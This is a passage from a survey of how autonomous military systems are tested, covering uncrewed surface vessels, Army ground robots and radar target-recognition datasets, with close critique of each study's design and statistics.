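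Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov (2020), in *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation*, developed a risk score for evaluating autonomous vessels and tried it on three vessels converging at 20 knots, an encounter each should treat as a roundabout. Ideal maneuvering scored 0.99. A common avoidance method that rules out velocities leading to a collision scored 0.78 there and averaged 0.69 over 100 randomized scenarios.

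The dissertation compares the new "good seamanship" planner with that method, velocity obstacles, and with a version of the planner that judges risk by the distance at closest approach. The table gives the share of the test space where each scored below 0.9, with its lowest score in parentheses.

| Encounters | Simulated scenarios | Good seamanship | Closest approach | Velocity obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
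| One ship, three conditions | 3,000 | 5.0% (0.71) | 8.7% (0.23) | 24.6% (0.32) |
| One ship, five conditions | 7,000 | 10.5% (0.59) | 11.2% (0.23) | 18.4% (0.19) |
| Two ships, seven conditions | 14,000 | 8.2% (0.13) | 11.8% (0.11) | 27.6% (0.05) |

These percentages are shares of the test space, not of the runs, because Stankiewicz weighted each scenario by the volume of test space around it to offset the search's bias toward low scores. They also do not show how often boats broke the rules, which the dissertation does not count. Stankiewicz chose the 0.9 cutoff to mark roughly the lowest fifth of the new planner's own scores. With the weights used in the score, a boat that ignored the rules but was otherwise perfect would still score 0.84.

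The comparison also favors the new planner because it tries to minimize the same kind of risk that the safety score measures. Collision rates are a fairer test, and the new planner had the lowest rate in all three sets, with no collisions in the encounters with one ship. For two ships, the dissertation reports a rate of 0.003 percent, which would be less than half a collision in 14,000 runs. The figure may be a share of the test space, or the column may list fractions mislabeled as percentages, which would make the rate 0.3 percent.

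In the search, the planner did worst when a fast ship that ignored the rules overtook the boat on a nearly parallel course. The boat had to hold its course until it judged that the other ship would not give way, which left little time to act. In one such run, the boat turned to port and passed slightly in front of the other ship, too close for safety. When two fast ships overtook on either side, the boat slowed down, then sped up again, and came within 35 meters of one of them. Ship captains and other experts had written 64 standard encounters by hand for comparison, but these covered only a small part of even the three-condition test space.

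Stankiewicz then let the boat exceed its normal speed in an emergency and ran the search again. Scores improved in the overtaking encounters but fell in some similar ones. When a ship approached at 11 to 12 meters per second, on the border between overtaking and crossing, the boat now ran alongside it, wavering between passing ahead and turning in a full circle. The old version had turned to starboard and let the ship pass. A tester who reran only the encounters the update was meant to fix would have missed the problem.

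The planner also steered the real boat through 14 encounters on Chesapeake Bay, with a safety pilot aboard. The other ships were simulated, with noise added to their tracks to imitate sensor error. The dissertation describes seven of the runs, and the boat maneuvered acceptably in all of them. When a crossing ship failed to give way, the boat held its course at first, then turned in a full circle to starboard, as instructors teach. The dissertation gives tracks for these runs but no scores, so they can't be compared numerically with the simulations. None of the seven repeats the fast overtaking encounters that the search had found hardest, and the trial did not test whether the boat could detect a real ship.

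### Capture the flag

In most of these tests the other vessels behaved simply. But in Project Aquaticus, a test program now based at the U.S. Military Academy, small uncrewed boats run by opposing software play capture the flag. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 competition with two boats on each side. A boat earned one point for grabbing the opponent's flag and two more for bringing it home, unless a defender "tagged" it by getting close enough on the defender's own side.

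Six teams took part in 22 games, which lasted a little over 3.5 hours in total. Some teams used hand-written rules, and the most successful of these sent both boats to attack until an opponent crossed the midline, then brought both back to tag it. Others used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards over many simulated games. A default team with one fixed attacker and one fixed defender served as a baseline. This was a field comparison, with no scenario search and no documented plan for balancing opponents or weather.

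| Mean per game | Default team | Rule-based | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 9 | 15 | 20 |
| Flags grabbed | 3 | 4 | under 1 |
| Flags brought home | 1 | 2 | under 1 |
| Opponents tagged | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 5 | 8 | under 1 |

The learned teams tagged as many opponents as the rule-based ones but hardly ever attacked. Beason and colleagues attribute the lack of attacking to the training rewards. They say the software captured a flag so rarely in simulation that it had little chance to learn that attacking could bring a reward. The learned boats also kept to the edges of the field, where strong wind and rough water pushed several of them out of bounds.

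A gap of 8 points to less than 1 is probably too large to be luck in individual games. But 22 games among six teams are a small sample of programs, and repeating a match between the same two programs provides little evidence about the methods behind them. The averages also combine games against different opponents and are given without the spread of scores. Other differences between the teams mattered too. A change of test site caused configuration errors in the learned teams' software and reduced the number of games. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory that entered a rule-based team had helped run the event, and it improved its strategy during the first few days. The results support only the conclusion that these learned programs played badly on the water that month. Beason and colleagues also want more work before drawing a definitive conclusion.

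### Navy voyages and announced demonstrations

In the Navy's longest published trial, the vessels met whatever traffic and weather came along. According to the U.S. Navy's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024), four prototypes covered 46,651 nautical miles between August 2023 and January 2024, mostly under autonomous navigation. Crews stayed aboard to step in when necessary. They did so 157 times, or once every 28 hours, according to Captain Scot Searles, the program manager, whose figures are reported in Valenti's *Stormy seas* (2024).

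Searles attributed more than two-thirds of these interventions to causes unrelated to autonomy, such as communications equipment and operators' convenience. Of the remaining 48, 17 concerned sensing and nine concerned maneuvering decisions. (The categories Valenti lists do not add up to 48.) Over the same operating hours, counting all 48 gives a rate of one every four days, while counting only the maneuvering decisions gives one every 20 days. Searles thought the crews were overcautious, but Valenti objects that they were doing their job and that a vessel that chases false contacts in bad weather has an autonomy problem. The objection is sound, because a planner can avoid only what the sensors report correctly, and the encounter tests on Chesapeake Bay and with the toolset deliberately excluded the effects of sensing and weather.

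Later announcements give less detail. Johns Hopkins APL's *Rapidly Fielding Autonomous Systems at Sea* describes a 2024 exercise in San Diego in which Navy operators used shared software to command three small reconnaissance boats and one Common USV, the type of boat on which the Navy's unmanned minesweeper is based. The boats held position relative to a moving vessel and avoided hazards, but the account gives no performance figures. The shipbuilder HII tested two small Watcher boats at sea in December 2025. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) relays the company's announcement that these tests, which included government-led assessments of the autonomy, were a success, but it gives no run counts or scores.

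The largest current effort is also at the demonstration stage. Barrett (2026), in *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing*, reported in June that seven companies would compete to supply the Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) lists the requirements as 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, in waves of about 8 feet, with up to 25 metric tons of payload. Companies that complete the demonstrations, due to end in December 2026, receive $15 million each and become eligible for production orders. In the article, Josh Richards points out that a long voyage demonstrates engineering, while repeated operations alongside other ships would test how commanders can use the vessel and what happens when communications degrade. No performance results had appeared by the end of November. In October, while the demonstrations were under way, Seck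 (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, reported the first deployment of a medium unmanned vessel.

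## Designed field experiments on ground robots

Starting in 2002, the Army Research Laboratory planned its trials of ground robots as formal designed experiments, beginning with the Demo III program's experimental unmanned vehicle (XUV), which the Army intended as a scout. The XUV followed a route of waypoints and steered around obstacles, mainly using a laser scanner with a range of about 40 meters. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) had called off-road perception "extremely limited" and noted that nobody had evaluated it in unknown terrain, at night or in bad weather.

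The trials were meant to determine whether the vehicle's navigation had reached level 6 on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale. Level 6 requires a prototype to work in a "relevant environment", and level 7 requires an operational one. The Army wanted the technology for Future Combat Systems, its program for a family of crewed and robotic vehicles.

### The Demo III trials

In *Study Design to Assess the Autonomous Mobility of the Experimental Unmanned Vehicle*, Bodt and Brodeen drafted a plan for one test site. The main experiment had five factors.

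| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Course | "Gold" (meant to be easier), "black" (meant to be harder) |
| Vehicle and its team of technicians | Two |
| Maximum speed | Low, high |
| Mission distance | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 meters |
| Offset | Line of sight or not, presumably between operators and vehicle |

These make 48 combinations. Running each three times gives 144 missions, planned over six days. A fully random order would have sent the teams back and forth between courses all day, so each team was to run six missions on one course in the morning and six on the other in the afternoon. This arrangement, called a split-plot design, compares speeds more precisely than courses. A single session can include both speeds under the same light and weather, but it covers only one course, so the courses are compared across 24 sessions rather than 144 separate runs.

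The weather could also change during the two days needed to run each full set of combinations. Bodt and Brodeen suggested dividing the set so that both speeds and both offsets were tested each day. A wet second day would then distort the estimate of the interaction between speed and offset, but not the estimate of either one's separate effect.

The main experiment had no night runs. A smaller one compared day with night and soldiers with technicians in 48 missions, each 1,000 meters long and run at the higher speed. Twelve of these were daytime runs taken from the main experiment, and Bodt and Brodeen acknowledged that they could only partly randomize the rest. Soldiers were also to drive ordinary Humvees around the courses as a baseline.

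The laboratory ran the trials in 2002 and 2003 in desert at Tooele Army Depot, Utah, and in rolling vegetated country and an urban area at Fort Indiantown Gap, Pennsylvania. According to the abstract published by the optics society SPIE, the three-site test followed a formal statistical design. The vehicles carried out 646 missions, covering about 560 kilometers in about 100 hours. They operated autonomously for 96 percent of the distance and 88 percent of the time.

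The share of time is the better measure of how much help the vehicles needed, because a stuck vehicle covers almost no ground while an operator frees it. Twelve percent of 100 hours is 12 hours, or a little over a minute per mission on average. That average could come from many short interventions or a few long ones, which would affect an operator trying to do another job very differently. The abstract also pools all the missions and gives no estimates of how much terrain, speed or darkness mattered.

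Such an estimate would have been hard to interpret for terrain anyway, because the testers had judged difficulty by what would be hard for a human driver. Shneier, Hong and colleagues (2004), in *Terrain Characterization for TRL-6 Evaluation of an Unmanned Ground Vehicle*, measured the off-road courses at Fort Indiantown Gap with a laser scanner on a Humvee. Their roughness index averaged 0.118 on the black course and 0.108 on the gold one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Vegetation was denser on the gold course, at 37 percent compared with 27 percent on the black. If the vehicle did about equally well on both, it may have coped with hard terrain, or the two courses may have been about equally hard.

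The emergency stops, when someone halted the vehicle to protect it from damage, were more informative about terrain. At a dry dam in Tooele, one vehicle chose the slope that looked gentler from a distance. The slope steepened near a tree as the vehicle crossed it sideways, and someone had to stop the vehicle before it tipped over. The route that worked looked steeper at first. In the urban area, the most frequent cause of emergency stops was a culvert about 0.8 meters deep, which the vehicle ran into when it cut corners. Shneier and colleagues attribute both problems largely to sensors with too short a range and too narrow a field of view.

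Driving direction was not on the list of factors, but it affected whether the vehicle detected a pile of logs on the black course. The vehicle always detected the logs when it drove counterclockwise and often missed them when it drove clockwise. The draft plan randomized the direction for each mission. This keeps direction from biasing the other comparisons, but its effect appears as unexplained scatter unless the analyst looks for it.

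The lead system integrator, the contractor managing Future Combat Systems, decided that the navigation system had reached level 6, and the laboratory described its findings as additional support for that decision. The definition of level 6 contains no numerical pass mark, so the 96 percent figure could not settle whether the system qualified. The designed experiment mattered because it varied the conditions enough to support the claim that the system had been tested in a relevant environment. The vehicle had demonstrated a fairly narrow ability to avoid local obstacles while following a predetermined route of up to 2 kilometers.

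### Escaping dead ends

When something blocked a robot's predetermined route, the Demo III software would back up 5, 10 and then 15 meters, looking for a way past each time, and then call for an operator if it found none. In April 2009 the laboratory returned to Fort Indiantown Gap to compare this software with two newer route planners. *Unmanned Ground Vehicle Two-Level Planning Technology Assessment* (Bodt, Childers and colleagues, 2010) gives the design and a log of every run, which makes this the best documented of the Army's ground-robot experiments described here.

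Both newer planners combined what the vehicle sensed nearby with a map of the wider area. The Dynamic Replanner added each blockage to the map and computed a new route. If the new route started more than 45 degrees off the vehicle's heading, a separate maneuvering program turned the vehicle around. The Field Cost Interface instead scored points on a circle around the vehicle by

total cost = local cost + 0.2 × global cost

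and headed for the cheapest. The local cost reflected the ground nearby and the vehicle's limited turning ability, and the global cost reflected the rest of the way to the goal. This planner did not have the maneuvering program.

The testers designed seven scenarios, each with a dead end that was missing from the vehicle's map. They first ran every combination of scenario and planner three times in a simulator, for 63 runs. In the field they built the blockages from barrels, cones and parked vehicles, allowed no operator help, and planned five runs of each combination. They skipped scenario 4 because it was nearly the same as scenario 3, and cut short the runs of the Demo III planner where it seemed certain to keep failing. That left 68 field runs, spread unevenly across the combinations.

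| Runs that reached the goal | Demo III planner | Dynamic Replanner | Field Cost Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow trail, way out behind the vehicle | 0 of 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| 2. Same trail, blocked further along | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 3. Narrow trail on a steep hill | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 5. Two blocked trails, long tree line on the map | 0 of 2 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 6. Same, tree line 100 meters shorter on the map | 0 of 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
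| 7. Deep dead end between trees | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All field runs | 33% | 64% | 48% |

The uneven number of runs per scenario raises the old planner's overall success rate, because nine of its 15 runs were in scenarios 2 and 7, the only ones it ever solved. Giving each scenario equal weight lowers its rate to 19 percent and leaves the other two planners' rates at about 63 and 48 percent. The case for the newer planners is therefore stronger than the totals suggest, although the old one had only one or two runs in four of the six scenarios.

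The totals are a poor basis for choosing between the two newer planners. A gap of 64 to 48 percent in so few runs could easily be chance, and Bodt and colleagues call the comparison unfair because only the Dynamic Replanner had the maneuvering program. That program also ended five runs by backing the vehicle into brush or trees that were not on its map, while nine Field Cost Interface runs ended because the vehicle had backed up too many times without finding a way out. The ranking also depended on the scenario. The Field Cost Interface reached the goal on the steep hill in two of three attempts, but the Dynamic Replanner never did.

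Scenarios 5 and 6 offer the cleanest comparison because they differed only in the tree line stored on the map. The line was shorter in scenario 6, which left the vehicle free to look for gaps in the real trees. The Field Cost Interface succeeded in two of five attempts in scenario 5 and in all five in scenario 6. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided in favor of scenario 6 about one time in 12, so the result is weak evidence that the stored map hindered the planner.

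Repeated runs in the field are not always independent. In Scenario 2, the testers had expected the old planner to fail, but it pushed through sparse brush beside the blockage, and each vehicle that got through flattened the brush for the next. If the runs were numbered in order, the first failed and the next eight succeeded, regardless of planner. The last three ended in emergency stops, two of them because the vehicle backed too close to the Humvee blocking the trail. The testers had mixed the planners within the scenario, so no single planner got all the easy runs.

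The simulator was useful for checking beforehand that the scenarios were hard enough, but its three repeats of each combination were almost identical and so added very little information. About half the field runs (48 percent) closely resembled a simulated one. The worst mismatch was in scenario 7, where the simulated trees left room to turn around. The Field Cost Interface escaped every time in simulation and never in the field. (The run log shows the old planner escaping every time in simulation too, though the summary tables count those runs as failures.)

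The testers also changed the 0.2 in the cost formula to 0.1, which gives more weight to nearby ground. In two extra runs of scenario 6, the vehicle circled the dead end twice before leaving, compared with an average of about four times at the old setting. One of the runs then ended in water the vehicle had not detected. Bodt and colleagues recommend more tests of the setting, since two runs on one piece of ground can't establish the best value.

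### Detecting people

The vehicle was still not safe around people with navigation at level 6. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described detecting and tracking people and moving vehicles from a robot traveling at up to 80 kilometers per hour as a recognized risk to Future Combat Systems. Sensors and algorithms at the time did not meet the program's requirements.

The laboratory ran five studies on this problem. In one of the earlier studies, an XUV drove past stationary and moving mannequins, moving vehicles, and clutter such as barrels and fire hydrants. According to the abstract in the SPIE library, three of the seven algorithms showed promise. They detected mannequins and vehicles with probabilities of 0.64 to 0.85 and misclassified objects with probabilities of 0.14 to 0.37. They detected moving mannequins slightly more often than stationary ones.

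The shortest detection distance was 19.38 meters, which leaves about 3.5 seconds to react at 20 kilometers per hour and less than 0.9 seconds at 80 kilometers per hour. These times apply only when the algorithm detects the person, and even with a detection probability of 0.85, it misses about one person in seven.

In September 2007, a test of eight algorithms used live pedestrians instead of the mannequins. The factors were vehicle speed, pedestrian speed and the amount of clutter. The pedestrians followed choreographed paths so that differences between fast and slow runs would not come from changes in their routes. A separate radio tracking system recorded everyone's actual position, which the testers needed in order to count the pedestrians that the algorithms missed.

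*A final evaluation of pedestrian detection and tracking from a moving platform* (Bodt and Camden, 2010) describes the last study, held on the NIST campus in 2009 with the same three factors and six algorithms. The testers recorded correct detections, misclassifications, false positives, the distance at first detection and how long each algorithm tracked a person. People stayed upright in the main experiment, but the testers also ran smaller side tests with groups, curved paths, partly hidden people and other postures. *Performance Measurements for Evaluating Static and Dynamic Multiple Human Detection and Tracking* (Bodt, Camden and colleagues, 2010) adds that a live display let the testers catch errors in the data while they could still repeat a run.

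The abstracts of the 2007 and 2009 studies describe these designs but do not give detection or false-alarm rates. The mannequin figures are therefore the only rates here, and they come from software that is now about two decades old, so they do not show how well a current robot detects people.

### Recent off-road trials

Accounts of newer trials describe much more capable vehicles but say less about test design. The best known cover RACER, an off-road autonomy program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Teams from Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Washington ran their own software on vehicles that DARPA supplied. They completed two rounds in California in 2022 and a third in the Mojave Desert from March 12 to 27, 2023. The third round included the program's first runs with nobody aboard, while a safety operator followed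 in another vehicle (Seed Daily, 2023).

Stuart Young, the program manager, told HSToday that vehicles in the third experiment drove significantly faster with less human interaction during runs. Speed and human interaction are close to the measures used for Demo III, but the article gives no speeds or intervention rates. Army Technology reports Young's view that running the software in comparable settings allows a direct comparison with an experienced human driver. Common vehicles and a human baseline are parts of a good design, but a reader would still need to know the conditions and the number of runs in each to tell whether a faster time came from better software or an easier course.

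The Army's first soldier experiment with robotic combat vehicles was meant to test whether a unit became more lethal when a crew in one vehicle controlled a robotic one. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that a platoon-sized group from the 4th Infantry Division would use modified Bradley fighting vehicles and M113 carriers as stand-ins for future vehicles. Such an experiment can inform tactics, but its result depends on the crews and the radio links as well as on the robot.

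The Army Research Laboratory held an assessment of ground robots from three companies at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, in July 2022. SAE International's *DEVCOM ARL FY22 Industry Autonomy Technology Assessment Final Report* (2023) describes the purpose as demonstrating and evaluating the technology. It does not present the assessment as a factorial experiment like those of 2003 and 2009.

More recently, companies have shown their vehicles in large military exercises. Overland AI's ULTRA, which changes course when its sensors detect a change in the terrain, appeared at Agile Spirit 2025, according to Joint Base San Antonio. From April 20 to May 8, 2026, it worked with American soldiers and Marines on breaching, fire support and defense in the Moroccan desert. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise*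 describes the event as a demonstration and reports no comparison across planned conditions. Such an exercise can show whether troops find a use for the vehicle, but the exercise plan sets the terrain and tasks, so testers may never repeat a failure on one stretch of ground under conditions that would explain it.

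## Target recognition in radar and camera images under changed conditions

Recognition software is easier to retest than an unmanned vehicle because testers can run the same stored images through every new version and see which ones it gets wrong. Choosing the images is harder. Software that learns from examples usually does well on images like the ones it learned from, so a test using only such images reveals little about how the software will handle a target vehicle seen from a new angle, fitted with extra equipment or half hidden by trees.

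Most of the public evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into an image of the ground. Strongly reflecting parts of a vehicle show up as bright points, and their pattern depends on the viewing direction. The depression angle is how steeply the radar points down, and the azimuth is the side of the vehicle that faces the radar, measured in degrees around the vehicle.

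### The MSTAR operating conditions

In the 1990s, DARPA and the Air Force's research laboratory ran a program called Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR). Its engineers wanted software that would predict a vehicle's radar image from a model of the vehicle. Keydel, Lee and Moore explained in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (1996) that engineers can adjust a model to a new situation, whereas software that compares images with stored measurements can handle only the situations in its library. The program used the term "extended operating conditions" for situations outside the library. These included a change in viewing angle, a turned turret or other moved part, added equipment, partial concealment, and differences between vehicles of the same type.

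Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997), in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, based the program's performance measures on these departures. They distinguished accuracy, robustness and extensibility by how the test data relate to the training data and to the conditions the software can model. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the report also states how far the test conditions were from the training conditions.

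The public MSTAR images cover some of these conditions much better than others. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, lists the images by vehicle serial number. Its counts add up to 14,557 images of 22 vehicles, excluding a reference object made of simple shapes.

| Condition | What the public images include |
|---|---|
| Vehicles of one type | 11 T-72 tanks, 3 BMP-2 infantry vehicles, and one each of eight other types |
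| Depression angle | All 22 vehicles at 15 and 17 degrees, four of them also at 30 and 45 |
| Moved parts | Three vehicles, only at 30 and 45 degrees |
| Added equipment | Fuel barrels on five T-72s and the T-62, with reactive armor on one of the T-72s |
| Concealment | None listed |

Only the T-72 has enough examples for a serious test of differences within a type. Testers also cannot run a full designed experiment that crosses these conditions, because the data lack many combinations, such as a turned turret at 15 degrees.

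Wise and colleagues turned the images into a test for software that keeps learning after deployment. The software starts with 72 images of one T-72 and 72 images of natural ground such as grass and forest canopy. In each of ten "missions", it then decides whether each of 120 images contains a target, and receives the correct answer after each decision. Some pairs of missions differ in only one condition. For example, missions 2 and 5 have the same targets in the same proportions, but mission 5 replaces backgrounds such as fences and tree lines with small buildings and other isolated man-made objects. Mission 10 differs from mission 1 in its targets, backgrounds and decoy objects, so if the software did poorly on mission 10, a tester could not tell from that result which of the three changes was responsible.

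The test scores the software's confidence as well as its decisions:

score = (E + 1 − D) / 2

E is the average gap between the target probability that the software reports and the share of images that really contain a target. D measures how well the reported probabilities separate targets from everything else, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Lower scores are better, but combining E and D in one number can mislead, so a tester needs to see both. If 40 percent of the images contain targets, software that reports 0.40 for every image has an E close to zero and a D of 0.5, for a score of about 0.25. Software that reports 0.51 for every target and 0.49 for everything else separates them perfectly and gets almost the same score.

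### How much a turned turret changes the image

Jones and Bhanu (2001), in *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images*, measured how much of a vehicle's radar image survives when its turret turns. They took the 40 strongest reflections from a real T-72 and a ZSU-23/4 antiaircraft gun and looked for them again with the turret turned 45 degrees to one side. On average, 16 percent were in exactly the same pixel and 56 percent were within one pixel. (A pixel covers roughly the radar's resolution of one foot or less.)

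In earlier simulated images, a T-72 kept about half of its 50 strongest reflections in exactly the same place when its turret was turned 60 or 90 degrees, compared with 17 percent for the real tank. The comparison is rough because the two sets of images also differed in depression angle and resolution. But software developed on the simulated images would have relied on reflections that mostly moved in the real ones.

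Turning the whole vehicle also has a large effect. In both the simulated and the real images, very few reflections persisted through even 5 degrees of rotation, so Jones and Bhanu stored a separate reference for every degree of azimuth.

### Near-perfect scores on the standard split

Most researchers now use MSTAR for a much easier test. They train on 3,671 images of ten vehicle types at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on 3,203 images at 15 degrees. Neural networks have scored close to 99 percent on this split for years. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) still describes it as the standard evaluation plan.

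Little changes between training and test. The counts by serial number add up to exactly 3,671 for training and 3,203 for test if the same 14 vehicles supply both sets. For eight of the ten types, the network is trained on one vehicle and tested on the same vehicle from 2 degrees lower, so the split cannot show whether it would recognize another vehicle of that type. Ross and Mossing (1999), in *MSTAR evaluation*, had named independence as a critical part of evaluating this kind of software, but the standard split has very little.

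A network can also use the ground around a vehicle to identify it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With the whole image, it scored 99.1 percent.

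Shaya writes that Schumacher and colleagues had already shown in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting ground that was identical in the training and test images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) adds that the shared ground normally hides this reliance, because a network that has learned the ground loses no accuracy when the test images show the same ground.

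Shaya's experiment shows that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not how much a network relies on it when the vehicle is also visible. A network trained only on the vehicles, with the surroundings blanked out, scored 98.5 percent, so high accuracy doesn't require the background. Belloni and colleagues, whose results Shaya reviews, tested this reliance more directly by editing the images given to a network that had already been trained. Removing the background cut its accuracy from 98 to 33 percent, almost as much as hiding the vehicle, which cut it to 27 percent. Part of both drops may come from the edited images being unlike those used in training, but a network that relied mainly on the vehicle should have lost much less accuracy when only the background was removed.

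### ATRNet-STAR

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset to replace MSTAR. The team, at China's National University of Defense Technology, used drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles, in two radar bands and in four polarizations (combinations of the orientations of the transmitted and received waves). The paper reports 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, and uses 97,375.

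Liu and colleagues tested ten recognition programs on fixed splits of the data, most of which change one condition between training and test. SARATR-X did best on the random split. Its developers had first trained it on a large collection of other radar images.

| Change between training and test | Best of ten programs | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
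| Polarization | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15 degrees to 30, 45 and 60 | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| Azimuth, from a 60-degree sector to the other 300 degrees | 29.0% | 26.4% |

The programs performed fairly well when the radar signal changed but badly when the view or place changed. Results on the random split were also a poor guide to which program to choose. ViT, a general-purpose image network, came last on the random split, with 76.4 percent, but did best on new azimuths. HDANet, which also learns to outline the vehicle, did best on new scenes but was fifth on the random split.

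ATRNet-STAR's random split shares some of the weakness of MSTAR's standard split, because images of the same vehicle in the same spot can appear in both the training and test sets. *SAR-GTR* (2025) uses ATRNet-STAR because so many programs had reached peak performance on MSTAR, but a researcher who reports only the random split loses most of the benefit of switching datasets.

These fixed splits, which are not a formal designed experiment, change one condition at a time, so they cannot show interactions, such as one between scene and depression angle. The vehicles are also civilian, and some of the cars differ only slightly from one another, so the scores should not be read as estimates for tanks.

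### Background and scene changes

Shaya repeated the blanking experiment on ATRNet-STAR with a ConvNeXt network, training it separately on each kind of image. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR standard split | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

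Guessing among 40 vehicles gives 2.5 percent accuracy, so on the random split the background was informative in this dataset too. The blanked square can have left little of the vehicles visible, though the ends of long ones or their radar shadows might have shown. On new scenes the background alone gave only 6.9 percent, hardly more than the 5.2 percent that a network got from the position of the square with no image.

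The network scored 96.8 percent on held-out images from the scenes it was trained on, which rules out a simple shortage of training images as the cause of the drop to 22.8 percent on new scenes. Liu and colleagues suspected interference from the background. Shaya's result partly supports them, since accuracy on new scenes rose by 8 points without the background. But most of the loss remained, as a network given only the vehicle still fell from 94.7 percent on familiar scenes to 30.8 percent on new ones. The square left some ground visible around most vehicles, which may explain some of the remaining loss. Buildings and trees also change the image of the vehicle by shadowing parts of it or adding their own reflections.

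This makes the new scenes the closest thing in these public datasets to a test of concealment. Of the ten programs Liu and colleagues tested, seven scored below 7 percent in woodland, and the best, HDANet, scored 27.6 percent. ConvNeXt scored 4.2 percent in their test and 20.0 percent in Shaya's, so training details matter a great deal. A low score for one version of a program is therefore weak evidence that its design cannot do better.

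Training on more radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X was first trained on about 180,000 of them, before Shaya adapted it to these tests. It matched ConvNeXt almost exactly on whole images in the two easier splits, but was 4 to 6 points better at identifying vehicles from the background alone. Shaya suggests that the model learned terrain texture from its earlier training, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

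### Gaps between viewing angles

Shaya's study of depression angle comes closest to a designed experiment. ATRNet-STAR has four angles, and Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of them, which covers 14 of the 16 possible sets. Each network received 230 images per vehicle type, so training on more angles did not mean training on more images. The table gives the results for training at a single angle, with results for held-out images at that angle in parentheses.

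| Trained at | Tested at 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88.0%) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | (87.8%) | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | (89.2%) | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | (82.8%) |

Across all 14 training sets, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. In MSTAR's standard split, the training and test angles differ by 2 degrees.

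Shaya concludes that accuracy depends largely on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. This holds on average, but a prediction for a particular case based only on the gap could be wrong by 20 points. At a gap of 15 degrees, individual results ranged from 37 to 73 percent. A network trained at 45 degrees did far better at 30 degrees than at 60, although both are 15 degrees away.

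Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. For tests at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0 percent, while splitting the images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9 percent. The split halved the number of images from 30 degrees, the more useful angle because it is closer to 45. This result applies to dividing a fixed number of images, so it is not a reason to avoid new angles when a program can pay for more flights.

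### Counting missing combinations

A test team with dozens of recorded conditions needs a way to find the gaps in its data before it looks at any errors. One approach is combinatorial coverage, which software testers developed to check whether their tests include every combination of a few settings. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted it to compare two sets of data. The measure is

missing share = combinations in the test data but not in the training data / combinations in the test data

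A value of 0 means the training data contain every combination in the test data, and 1 means they contain none.

Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, worked through an example with overhead color images. A network learned to tell planes from other objects in about 22,000 images of Southern California, then had to do the same in about 10,000 images of Northern California. The team described each image by 12 properties, such as its average redness and how much its brightness varied, and sorted each property into three bins. Pairing each bin with the label "plane" or "no plane" gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible combinations. The southern images contained 60 of them and the northern images 67. Eight of the 67 northern combinations (0.12) were missing from the southern images, and one of the 60 southern combinations (0.02) was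 missing from the northern images.

All eight missing combinations involved planes, four in dark images and four in images with highly varied color or brightness. The network's training images included no planes under those conditions. Its accuracy in the north was 93 percent, below the team's target of 98 percent. The team reports that a network trained in the north and tested in the south had no such problem. The measure therefore correctly indicated which network would have trouble, though this result comes from only one pair of regions.

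The team then used the gaps to choose new training images, this time looking for missing combinations of five properties. Adding 146 or 157 northern images with such combinations raised accuracy to 96 or 97 percent, compared with 95 percent when the same number of northern images were chosen at random.

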